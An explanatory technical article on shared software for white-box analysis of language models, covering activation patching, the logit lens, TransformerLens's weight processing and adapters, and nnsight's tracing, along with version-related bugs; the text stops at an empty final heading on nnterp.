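# Shared software for running white-box analyses across language model families

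## What does a white-box analysis need from software?

A white-box analysis studies a neural network by reading or changing its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, or its activations, which are the vectors of numbers the network computes as it processes an input. A black-box study uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers use white-box analyses on large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, to find out where a model stores a fact or which of its parts produce a given behaviour. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network's computation.

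A black-box test sends text to a model and reads the text it returns, so one script works on nearly any model. A white-box analysis has to access the internals of the running program, which differ between models. Developers release models in families, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Members of a family share most of their design, but each family has its own code, with its own names and layouts. White-box analysis is possible on open-weight models because anyone can download their trained parameters, whereas outsiders can use closed-weight models only through the developer's interface. A handful of shared tools now let a researcher write an analysis once and run it on many families of open-weight models.

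### From token to prediction

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that read text from left to right and predict what comes next. They first split the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) describes this process in the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model uses an embedding matrix to convert each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers, then adds information about the token's position.

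That vector then passes through 48 blocks, or layers. Each block reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the running vector is therefore the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers communicate only through it. Each token position has its own stream.

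A block has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head (a layer has many, side by side) multiplies the vector x at each position j by a matrix to get a smaller "value" vector, v_j = W_V x_j. It then mixes the values according to a table of weights A, so that position i receives r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and a second matrix W_O maps r_i back to the width of the stream. The weights in A depend on how well the vectors at the two positions match, and a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small network that works on each position separately. Leaving normalization aside, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the standard block in one line, which in simplified notation reads

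h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)))

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after block ℓ. The MLP reads a stream to which attention has already added its share.

Normalization rescales the vector to a standard size before each part uses it, usually with a learned multiplier for every coordinate. The model normalizes the vector once more after the last block. The output matrix, or unembedding, then turns the 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. The model makes a prediction at every position of the prompt. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chat window hides this, along with the fact that the program appends each new token to the text and runs the whole model again to get the next one.

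Because every layer adds to the same stream, a researcher can apply the output matrix early. This technique is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the same post. It takes the stream after, say, block 20, applies the final normalization and the output matrix, and shows which tokens rank highest. On GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and later layers came closer to the final prediction. After "model with 175", for instance, the middle layers favoured "million", but the final prediction was a comma. The lens is an approximation, though. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

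### Hooks

The program normally discards these intermediate vectors right after using them, so researchers access them with hooks. Developers write most open-weight models in PyTorch, a Python library that builds a network from nested modules. The model is a module that contains a module for each block, and each block contains modules for its attention and MLP. Every module has a forward function that computes its output. A forward hook is a function the researcher writes, which PyTorch runs just after the module's forward function.

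PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* attaches a hook to all modules at once. According to its documentation, the hook receives the module, its input and its output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output and everything downstream runs on the replacement; otherwise, the computation continues unchanged. The researcher also gets a handle for removing the hook. A few lines of Python can therefore both read a model and alter it, provided the hook is attached to the right module. A hook point is a named place in the forward pass where outside code can do this.

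According to the documentation, the hook receives only the inputs that the model's code passes by position, not those passed by keyword. This affects portability because the residual stream will be among the hook's inputs in one implementation and missing in another, depending on how the programmer wrote the call to the layer.

### A patching experiment by hand

Activation patching uses hooks to read an activation from one run and write it into another, then measures the change in the output. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this by asking how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The contrasting prompt, "The Louvre is in", changes only the landmark.

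Suppose the researcher picks the residual stream after layer 20 at the last position, which holds the word "in". The experiment takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the Louvre prompt, and a hook saves the vector at that position. In the second, the model processes the Colosseum prompt with no changes. In the third, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, and a hook replaces the vector at that position with the saved one. The logits below are invented for illustration.

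| Run | Logit for "Rome" | Logit for "Paris" | Rome minus Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre prompt (source) | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| Colosseum prompt (destination) | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| Colosseum prompt with the patch | 11 | 12 | −1 |

The patch moved the logit difference from +4 to −1, half of the 10-point gap between the two undisturbed runs. Both prompts end in the same word, so any information about the landmark in the saved vector must have come from earlier positions through attention in the first 20 layers. The other half of the gap remains because the layers above 20 can still read the unpatched streams at "Colosseum". Patching the same position after the last layer would have been uninformative, since it reproduces the Louvre run's output by construction. To find the depth at which the effect appears, researchers repeat the patch at every layer and position. With 48 layers and five positions,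 that takes 240 patched runs for a single pair of prompts.

Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and patched it into "The Colosseum is in the city of" at the same layer. The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris", even though the logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for the same vector. Reading a vector with the logit lens therefore doesn't measure its effect on the output.

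The direction of the copying determines what the experiment tests. The clean prompt shows the behaviour and the corrupted prompt does not. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the original activations were necessary. If an answer needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing, since B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either component suffices, restoring A works and corrupting A does no harm. Real models contain this kind of redundancy, with backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. Noising one component at a time will therefore understate how much the usual head contributes.

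Patching results also hold only for the prompts used to produce them. Swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Swapping "the city of" for "the country of" would locate the parts that select which attribute to recall, and those may be different.

### What the code has to know

To do all this, the script needs some facts that the mathematics leaves out, such as where the layers are. GPT-2's implementation in Hugging Face Transformers, the standard public collection of model code, keeps them at `model.transformer.h`, while Llama's keeps them at `model.model.layers` (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). A patching script written for GPT-2 therefore stops on Llama with an error before it has computed anything, even though the blocks do the same job in both models.

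That failure is at least easy to notice. The script also has to handle the format of each layer's output, and mistakes there can go unnoticed. Some implementations return the residual stream as a bare tensor (an array of numbers), and others return a tuple, a Python sequence whose first item is that tensor. Dumas reports that the Qwen and Llama layers switched from tuples to tensors in version 4.54 of Transformers, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

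The residual stream usually has three axes: the prompt's place in the batch, the token position, and the coordinate. Code written for a layer that returns a tuple uses `output[0]` to unpack the tensor and `[:, -1]` to select the last token of every prompt. If the layer returns a bare tensor, `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch, and `[:, -1]` selects the last coordinate at every token. A script that sets this selection to zero runs without an error and changes the output a little, so the researcher records a small effect for an intervention that was never applied.

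The software also has to handle differences in how tokenizers split text. Lincroft and colleagues mention that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and that each model tokenizes differently. The second token may be a whole landmark name in one model and one of four pieces of it in another. A patch between two landmark names with different numbers of tokens has to match positions by meaning or count back from the end. Many vocabularies also have one token for a word that follows a space and another for the same letters without the space, so a script that reads the logit of the wrong one mismeasures the answer. Dumas's library handles this by tracking the first token of an answer in both forms.

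These facts are simple, but someone has to supply them for every model family and keep them up to date. The post *auto matching hidden layers in pytorch llms* calls one way of doing this "a never-ending battle as new models are released", and proposes that software guess the layer names, since all transformer language models share the same basic series of attention and MLP blocks. Guessing can locate a layer, but what the layer returns and how the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" still need checking.

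### Three questions about portability

When someone claims that an analysis "works on" another model, the claim may answer any of three separate questions.

*Does the code run?* This depends on addresses, return values and shapes. It is the easiest question to test, but as the tuple example shows, running without errors guarantees little.

A white-box analysis needs a tool that agrees numerically with the original model. Some tools contain their own implementation of each architecture, and Dumas cautions that such rewriting may introduce subtle differences from the original. Agreement within a stated tolerance is called parity, and a claim of parity has to specify which values agree. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the residual stream, by rotating all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Two versions of a model can therefore give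 identical probabilities but have quite different internal activations. This difference wouldn't affect a study of outputs, but it would invalidate one that saves an activation from one version and loads it into the other.

A finding may not carry over to another model family even when the software works correctly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions on the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. nostalgebraist had foreseen how this could happen. If each layer rotated its vectors before working on them, all the information would survive, but the output matrix could no longer decode it. Belrose and colleagues fit a separate translation for each layer before decoding, and on GPT-Neo this recovers sensible intermediate guesses. The failure on GPT-Neo therefore seems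 to have come from the lens, and a researcher who had concluded that the model forms no early guesses would have been wrong.

### Where the shared tools came from

The first well-documented tool of this kind was *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a private system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built for its own interpretability team. Researchers could already attach PyTorch hooks to small models in a notebook, but there was no obvious way to extend this method to a model too large for one computer. Garcon ran the model on a server and offered named "probe points", such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. A researcher sent a function to a probe point, and the function could save the tensor there or return a new one in its place, a convention taken from PyTorch. The team came to use Garcon for essentially all its interpretability work, even on models small enough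 for a notebook, partly because the interface was always the same. Its core, about 1,000 lines of code, depended closely on Anthropic's own model code and infrastructure, so other laboratories could copy the idea but had little use for the program.

Neel Nanda, one of Garcon's co-authors, later left Anthropic to do independent research and then wrote TransformerLens, an open-source library. In its documentation, he recalls getting "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He writes that there was excellent software for using and training models but very little for examining their internals. He credits Garcon as the inspiration for the library's core features. He had in mind users without a company's infrastructure, working on a small model in a free online notebook.

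## How does TransformerLens give different models the same hook points?

TransformerLens has used two designs, and both give researchers the same hook points on GPT-2 and Llama. The older one, HookedTransformer, copies a model's weights into the library's own transformer implementation. The newer one, TransformerBridge, was released with version 3.0 on 17 April 2026 and attaches hooks to the Hugging Face implementation. By default, HookedTransformer also changes the weights as it loads them, so the two designs give different activations for the same model and prompt, even when the predictions agree.

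### One implementation for every model

HookedTransformer is a single program that branches according to a configuration, which sets the number of layers, the width of the residual stream and other properties of the model. In the source listing in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, for example, one setting selects among four kinds of normalization layer. For each model family, contributors also had to write a conversion that rearranged the Hugging Face weights to fit HookedTransformer.

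Users can write an analysis once and reuse it across models because the hook names stay the same. In every model, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` refers to the residual stream entering the first block, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` refers to that block's table of attention weights. The function `run_with_cache` returns the logits and a dictionary of activations stored under these names, and `run_with_hooks` runs the model with the researcher's own functions attached. A patching experiment can be written as a loop over layer numbers. Moving it from GPT-2 to Llama means changing the model's name and checking how the prompts split into tokens.

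With a single implementation, each new architecture required new implementation work. Jonah Larson, a software engineer who became the library's primary maintainer in February 2026, calls the single implementation "a beautiful design in theory" in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), but says adding models to it was the biggest pain point of versions 1 and 2. He writes that support lagged behind the field while requests for specific models piled up. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, an appeal for money to build the replacement, also cites the work of reimplementing and checking each architecture. It adds a second motive, which is that some researchers work in closed environments on models that are not on Hugging Face.

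The other drawback was the divergence from the original that Dumas warns of. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.0 brought a number of models "closer to how they behave in Transformers", which implies that they had behaved differently before. One fix was for the Bloom models, which had produced strange outputs when the library reused stored keys and values from earlier tokens. *Releases* also lists a correction to Llama's rotary position embeddings in version 2.15.1. These embeddings encode a token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so a mistake in them can change what each head attends to without causing an error.

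Copying a model into TransformerLens could even change a constant. A reader's comment under *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* gives code for loading that modified GPT-2 into HookedTransformer. The code has to reset a constant in the normalization layers by hand because, the comment explains, TransformerLens overwrites it.

### Why the library rewrites weights

HookedTransformer also deliberately changed models. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split the final difference between two logits into contributions from each component, a technique called direct logit attribution. Normalization complicates this because the stream passes through it before reaching the output matrix. Researchers usually treat the normalizer's scale as fixed for a given prompt, which makes the remaining operation linear. The library then simplifies that operation by moving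 constants from one place to another. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module lists the steps, each of which can be justified with a little algebra.

LayerNorm, the kind of normalization in GPT-2, takes a vector x, subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

x̂ = (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds another, giving γ⊙x̂ + β, where ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. A linear layer with weights W and bias b comes next. Writing diag(γ) for the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere,

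W(γ⊙x̂ + β) + b = (W diag(γ))x̂ + (Wβ + b)

The right-hand side is a linear layer applied directly to x̂. The library computes the new weights and bias once, stores them in place of W and b, and drops γ and β from the normalizer. This is called folding the LayerNorm. The layer's output stays the same, but a hook between the normalizer and the linear layer now returns x̂ rather than γ⊙x̂ + β.

The library next adjusts the matrices that write to the stream so that everything written to it has mean zero. This has no effect on anything that reads the stream through LayerNorm, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. The library replaces each writing matrix W_out with (I − **11**ᵀ/d)W_out, where I is the identity matrix, **1** is the vector of all ones, and d is the width of the stream. It treats the biases the same way.

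Centring is safe only if every component that reads the vector subtracts the mean. Llama and many other recent families use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting the mean. For example, RMSNorm divides the vector (5, 1) by √13, about 3.61, and returns roughly (1.39, 0.28). If the vector is centred first, it becomes (2, −2), and RMSNorm returns (1, −1). The next layer would receive a different input, so a tool has to skip centring for these models. Folding still works because it only requires a linear layer after the multiplication.

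The library also centres the output matrix. It subtracts from each column the average over the vocabulary, which lowers all the logits at a position by the same amount c. The softmax cancels this:

e^(ℓᵢ−c) / Σₖ e^(ℓₖ−c) = e^(ℓᵢ) / Σₖ e^(ℓₖ)

Centring changes individual logits but preserves probabilities and the differences between logits. In the previous section's patching table, "Rome minus Paris" would stay at +4, but the 14 for "Rome" could change to almost any value.

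The last default step moves the biases on attention's value vectors into the attention layer's output bias. A head's weights A_ij sum to 1 over the positions j, so the weighted average of the vectors W_V x_j + b_V equals the weighted average of the W_V x_j, plus b_V, however the head distributes its attention. The output matrix turns b_V into the constant W_O b_V, which the library adds to the output bias. The value vectors then no longer include b_V.

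### Same prediction, different activations

A toy model has a residual stream of width 2, one layer and a vocabulary of two tokens, "Rome" and "Paris". The embedding writes (4, 3) and the layer adds (1, −2), so the final stream is (5, 1). Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so x̂ = (1, −1), ignoring ε. With γ = (2, 1) and β = (0, 1), the vector entering the output matrix is (2, 0). The output matrix has the row (3, 1) for "Rome" and (1, 2) for "Paris", with no bias, so the logits are 6 and 2.

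In weight processing, centring the writing weights turns the embedding into (0.5, −0.5) and the layer's contribution into (1.5, −1.5). Folding gives the output rows (6, 1) and (2, 2) with biases 1 and 2. Centring these rows and biases over the vocabulary gives (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5) with biases −0.5 and 0.5.

| Quantity | Original weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after the embedding | (4, 3) | (0.5, −0.5) |
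| Stream after the layer | (5, 1) | (2, −2) |
| Vector entering the output matrix | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Logits for "Rome" and "Paris" | 6 and 2 | 2 and −2 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 98.2% | 98.2% |

Every activation in the table differs between the original and processed versions, and whether that matters depends on the experiment. Suppose a researcher saves the final stream, (5, 1), from the original version and patches it into the processed one. The output doesn't change, because the normalizer subtracts the mean anyway. But if she patches in the vector entering the output matrix, (2, 0), the processed model gives logits of 3.5 and −3.5, and the probability of "Rome" rises to 99.9%. The patch should have had no effect, because both activations come from the same prompt.

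### TransformerBridge and its adapters

TransformerBridge leaves the Hugging Face model as it is and uses an architecture adapter to map the model's modules onto a small set of common components: embedding, attention, MLP, normalization and block. Each component has its own hook points. Supporting a new architecture requires a new adapter, which takes far less code than a new implementation.

TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires an adapter to define three things. The first is a set of configuration attributes. Llama's adapter sets the normalization type to "RMS" and the position embedding to "rotary", while GPT-2's sets them to "LN" and "standard". Another attribute records whether the MLP has a gate, an additional matrix whose output multiplies the MLP's hidden values.

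The component mapping comes next. It pairs each common name with the path of the module in the Hugging Face code.

| Common name | Llama | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` |
| `blocks` | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` |
| `ln1` (before attention) | `input_layernorm` | `ln_1` |
| `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
| Queries, keys and values | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | `c_attn`, one layer for all three |
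| Attention output | `o_proj` | `c_proj` |
| `mlp` input | `up_proj`, plus `gate_proj` | `c_fc` |
| `mlp` output | `down_proj` | `c_proj` |
| `ln_final` | `model.norm` | `transformer.ln_f` |
| `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

Attention compares vectors called queries and keys to determine how much one position draws on another. Llama computes queries, keys and values with three separate matrices. GPT-2 computes them with one matrix and splits the result into three, so its adapter uses a special component that performs the split and places a hook on each part.

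Finally, the adapter contains weight conversions, rules for reshaping tensors. Hugging Face stacks the query weights of all heads into one matrix, whereas analysis code usually uses one matrix per head. The rule `(n h) m -> n m h` takes a matrix with n·h rows and m columns and returns n matrices of size m × h. With 32 heads of 128 numbers each and a stream of width 4,096, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix becomes 32 matrices of 4,096 × 128. In many newer models, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the rule for keys and values needs a different n.

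Mistakes in this last part can be hard to notice. The TransformerLens repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, includes notes on fixes from the summer of 2026. The adapters for GLM and StarCoder2 had no bias-reshaping rule that accounted for shared heads. GLM crashed when a user requested weight processing. StarCoder2 ran, but its log-probabilities were off by 0.032, just above the project's tolerance of 0.03. After the fix, the discrepancy was under one millionth.

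To load a model, the bridge reads its Hugging Face configuration, looks up the adapter for the architecture named there, translates the settings into the library's own terms and registers the hooks. The lookup depends on the exact name. According to the same notes in TransformerLens, MPT models failed to load for a time, even though their adapter worked, because their configurations used the name `MptForCausalLM` and the library had only `MPTForCausalLM`.

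### How much of the original survives

The bridge mostly applies the familiar interface to the real Hugging Face model, as Larson's announcement describes, but attention is a partial exception. Researchers often want to read or change the table of attention weights, which the fastest implementations of attention never store. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* explains that the bridge therefore uses "eager" attention, a slower version that computes the table explicitly. For many architectures, the bridge also recomputes attention in its own code.

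Recomputing attention brings back, on a smaller scale, the risk that TransformerLens's results diverge from the original model's. While adding Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, developers found that the recomputed attention paired coordinates for the rotary embedding as Llama does. ERNIE pairs them differently, and the error changed some logits by as much as 13.6. Another bug left the wrappers permanently in training mode, so any model with non-zero dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training, could give different results on repeated runs of the same prompt. The TransformerLens repository notes list both fixes. For architectures whose attention is too unusual, the adapters leave the whole computation to the Hugging Face code, which removes this risk but also some of the hooks.

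According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, giving up the library's own implementation also means that the bridge can't start a forward pass at a chosen layer, because the loop over layers now belongs to the Hugging Face code. Starting partway would make patching experiments more efficient. A patch at layer 20, for example, leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they would only need to be computed once.

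### Names and aliases

In the new naming scheme, each component has a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`, so the residual stream enters block 0 at `blocks.0.hook_in` and leaves it at `blocks.0.hook_out`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* also gives the shape of each activation. The stream has the same three axes whatever the underlying layer returns, which prevents the mix-up between tuples and tensors. Old names such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` still work as aliases. Larson expects the aliases to last through all of version 3 and lists their removal among the possible changes for version 4.

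A shared name still needs checking, because the same page lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the output of attention. In a standard block these differ by the entire stream that entered the block, so the two descriptions can't both be correct. A researcher can find out which is correct by adding `blocks.{i}.hook_in` to the attention output and comparing. On some architectures, an alias also refers to a different place than before. According to TransformerLens, the old hooks on attention's inputs return the stream before normalization in most models, but the stream after attention in OLMo 2 and models built like BERT.

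### What "supported" means

At release, Larson put coverage at 48 architectures and 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. By early September 2026, according to the project's introduction, coverage had grown to more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families.

These totals count models that have a matching adapter. Hugging Face hosts thousands of variants fine-tuned from the same few designs, so one adapter for Llama adds all of Llama's variants. A model can be supported without having been tested. After a survey of Hugging Face on 7 July 2026, the TransformerLens repository notes list 15,585 supported models and 1,109 verified ones, or 7%. The function `check_model_support` returns separate values for `is_supported` and `verified`. But the function that lists supported models includes unverified ones by default, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers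 module* shows.

An untested fine-tune of a tested model will probably work, since it runs through the same code with different weights. This is less certain when the tested model was a miniature with random weights, as it was for several families too large for the maintainers' hardware. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models` module selects the most-downloaded untested models of each architecture first, so a popular model is more likely to have been verified. A later section explains how the tests work.

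### Why an old notebook gives new numbers

The bridge applies no weight processing when it loads a model. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. An old notebook that loaded GPT-2 with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` got folded and centred weights by default. With the new loading call, `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers`, the same notebook gets the original weights, so it may run to the end but produce different results.

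Suppose the notebook performs direct logit attribution on "Rome" minus "Paris" in the toy model. It takes what each component wrote to the stream, divides by the standard deviation of 2, and multiplies by the difference between the two output rows. With processed weights, that difference is (4, −1). The embedding contributes 1.25 and the layer 3.75, and adding the bias difference of −1 gives the true value of 4. With the original weights, the row difference is (2, −1), and the same code attributes 2.5 to the embedding and 2 to the layer. The total is 4.5 instead of 4, and the embedding now ranks above the layer. The model hasn't changed, but the code assumes that γ is already inside the output matrix and that the stream has mean zero.

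Attention patterns, probabilities and logit differences should agree between the two versions up to rounding. Direct logit attribution, the logit lens and measures of the residual stream's norm may give different results. For these, TransformerLens recommends calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading, which applies the old defaults and restores the old names. With the `no_processing` option, it restores only the names. Code that explicitly reads the normalization parameters doesn't need the old weights, so it can work on the same numbers as other tools built on Hugging Face.

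Compatibility mode preserves what a model computes only if the algebra behind it holds for that architecture. Arcee's Trinity models apply an extra normalization to each layer's output just before adding it to the stream, and folding changed what these models compute. On the 6-billion-parameter Trinity-Nano-Preview, the average loss rose from 2.34 to 10.87, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 10% to 0.002%. A tiny model with random weights and the same design had passed its tests, and Trinity-Nano-Preview had passed every check that left the weights unprocessed. The developers have since disabled folding for this architecture.

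Rounding causes a milder problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs. A tiny numerical difference can change which MLPs the token goes to, and this can produce a much larger difference in the output. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports that Mixtral, one such model, has logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 at half precision. The page advises users to leave the weights unprocessed or to compute at higher precision.

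HookedTransformer is still available, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it. TransformerLens' *Contributing* says that the maintainers have also suspended HookedTransformer's acceptance tests because of a technical fault, so changes to the old code are "essentially untested" at that level. Anyone who wants to reproduce a result from 2023 is better off installing the library version that the original study used. People who save activations for others should record the loading path and processing options, because the tensors have the same names and shapes whichever were used.

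## How do nnsight and nnterp reach inside a model without rewriting it?

TransformerBridge runs the Hugging Face implementation, but someone still has to write an adapter for each architecture. nnsight, a Python library from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), works without adapters. NDIF is a project at Northeastern University that also runs large models for remote users. nnsight exposes whatever modules a PyTorch model contains, under the names the model's developers chose. nnterp is a thin layer on top of nnsight that adds names shared across models.

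### Writing code inside a trace

A researcher starts by wrapping the model with nnsight, which creates a wrapper for every module and keeps the model's structure. The ninth block of GPT-2 therefore stays at `model.transformer.h[8]`, since indexing starts at zero. Each wrapper has an `.input` and an `.output`. According to NDIF's *nnsight* documentation for version 0.8.4, wrapping works for any PyTorch network, even a stack of two linear layers. nnsight also includes ready-made wrappers for Hugging Face models, image-generating diffusion models and vLLM, a program for running language models quickly.

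She then opens a tracing context, a Python `with` block that contains her reads and writes as ordinary code. The experiment with the Louvre and the Colosseum takes two of them:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace("The Louvre is in"):
    saved = model.transformer.h[8].output[:, -1].save()

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
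    model.transformer.h[8].output[:, -1] = saved
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The first trace saves GPT-2's residual stream at the last token, after the ninth of 12 blocks. The second runs the other prompt, replaces the corresponding vector with the saved one and keeps the resulting logits. The researcher doesn't have to write hook functions or remove them afterwards.

When the tracing block ends, nnsight discards every value that wasn't saved with `.save()`. Saving marks a tensor but doesn't copy it, so if a user saves a layer's output and then edits it in place in the same trace, the saved tensor changes too. To keep the original, the user has to call `.clone()` before making the edit.

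### The intervention graph

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes this kind of experiment as an addition to the model's computation graph, C = (V, A, E). The nodes in V are values, such as activations, and the nodes in A are operations, which in nnsight correspond to PyTorch modules. The directed edges in E connect values to operations and operations to values, without forming a loop.

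An intervention adds a smaller graph, (V′, A′, E′), for the researcher's own calculations. Two sets of arrows connect it to the model:

G ⊆ V × A′ (getters)

S ⊆ V′ × A (setters)

A getter passes a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations, and a setter passes one of her results back to an operation in the model. All the pieces she adds make up the intervention graph.

In the paper's example, the prompt is "The truth is the", and the researcher sets three neurons in one MLP of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 at the last token, which makes the model continue with "lie". One part of the graph gets the input to the MLP's final matrix, selects the three neurons and sets them, and another part gets and saves the model's output. The same intervention takes three lines of code in nnsight and six with standard PyTorch hooks.

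The combined graph must not contain a loop either. If a getter reads value v and a setter writes to operation a, the model must have no path from a to v. For example, a researcher can double the output of layer 5 and pass it to layer 6, but she can't use the output of layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same pass, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. The rule has to apply to each connected piece of the intervention separately. Otherwise it would forbid the neuron example, which writes to an MLP and then reads the model's output.

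In this design, the lines inside the `with` block operated on placeholders and added nodes to the graph, and nnsight ran the graph with the model only after the block closed. The library could check tensor shapes and data types in advance. Because the graph was a data structure, a user could store it or send it to another machine, as NDIF's remote service required.

### From a graph to running code

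nnsight has since changed how it executes an experiment. NDIF's *nnsight* documentation for version 0.6.2 explains that the library captures the source code of the `with` block, skips the block itself and runs the captured code in a worker thread, a second line of execution inside the same program. When the code asks for a module's `.output`, the thread waits. The model runs until that module has finished, and a PyTorch hook then passes the real tensor to the thread. The researcher's lines run on it, and the model continues with any value she has changed. nnsight therefore still relies on hooks, but it places them itself.

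The documentation for version 0.8.4 describes the same behaviour for the user, with a read returning the real tensor once the model reaches the module. The library no longer builds and runs an intervention graph, though the graph is still a good description of what an experiment reads and writes.

This makes the code easier to write, since an ordinary `if` statement can test an activation's value, which wasn't available yet with placeholders. But the researcher now has to access modules in the order the model runs them. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* gives the example of reading layer 2 before layer 1, which fails because the model has already passed layer 1 by the time the code tries to read it. A graph wouldn't need this rule, since it records which values depend on which, regardless of the order of the lines.

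Mistakes of this kind are visible because nnsight raises an error. A loop over generated tokens with no upper limit is harder to notice. nnsight keeps waiting for another token and never runs the lines after the loop.

Running in order also lets the user end a pass early. In a study that only needs layer 5, the user can call `tracer.stop()` after reading that layer, and the model skips the remaining layers. NDIF says this often makes such studies two to five times faster on large models.

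### What the user inherits

nnsight runs the original code with the original weights. There is no second implementation to diverge from the first, and nothing folds or centres the weights. Coverage is also as wide as PyTorch's, so a new architecture needs no new code in nnsight.

nnsight also loads models faster. In tests run before TransformerBridge existed, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B and nnsight took 6.0. They attribute the difference to TransformerLens converting the weights to its standard format. Patching a batch of 32 prompts took about a third of a second in both. On GPT-2 XL, patching took nearly three times as long in TransformerLens as in nnsight, though both took well under a second.

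In exchange, the researcher has to handle each model's names and return types. Return types are harder because they can change between versions of Hugging Face Transformers, even when the model stays the same.

### The change in Transformers 4.54

Version 4.54 cleaned up the library's code. According to the release notes, Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, the developers cut the files for the standard Llama models to about 500 lines to make them more readable. The switch from tuples to tensors that Dumas reports for Llama and Qwen layers came in the same version.

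Its effect on a script that still uses `output[0]` depends on the rest of the line. In the table, the batch has 32 prompts of 10 tokens each, and the stream has a width of 4,096.

| Code | If the layer returns a tuple | If the layer returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | Every prompt (32 × 10 × 4,096) | First prompt only (10 × 4,096) |
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Zeroes the stream for all 32 prompts | Zeroes the stream for one prompt |
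| `output[0][:, -1]` | Last token of every prompt (32 × 4,096) | Last coordinate at each token of the first prompt (10 numbers) |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | Last token of every prompt (32 × 4,096) | Error, because the tensor has only two axes left |

Only the last line fails visibly. The second line is probably the most misleading. Suppose zeroing a layer lowers the logit difference by 3.2 on every prompt. The faulty script zeroes the layer for only one prompt in 32, so the measured drop averages 0.1, and the researcher concludes that the layer hardly matters.

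Testing the script on a single prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because the first prompt is then the whole batch and `output[0][:] = 0` does what the researcher intended. The error appears only when she runs the script on the full dataset.

GPT-2 went through the same change in nnsight's documentation. For version 0.6.2, NDIF described GPT-2's layers as returning tuples, and its introductory example contained the line `model.transformer.h[0].output[0][:] = 0`. For version 0.8.4, NDIF describes the output of a GPT-2 block as a plain tensor and has dropped the `[0]` after `output` from the example. In a current installation, the older line edits only the first prompt of a batch. Removing every such `[0]` from a script isn't safe either, since some modules, including attention, still return tuples.

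### Common names from nnterp

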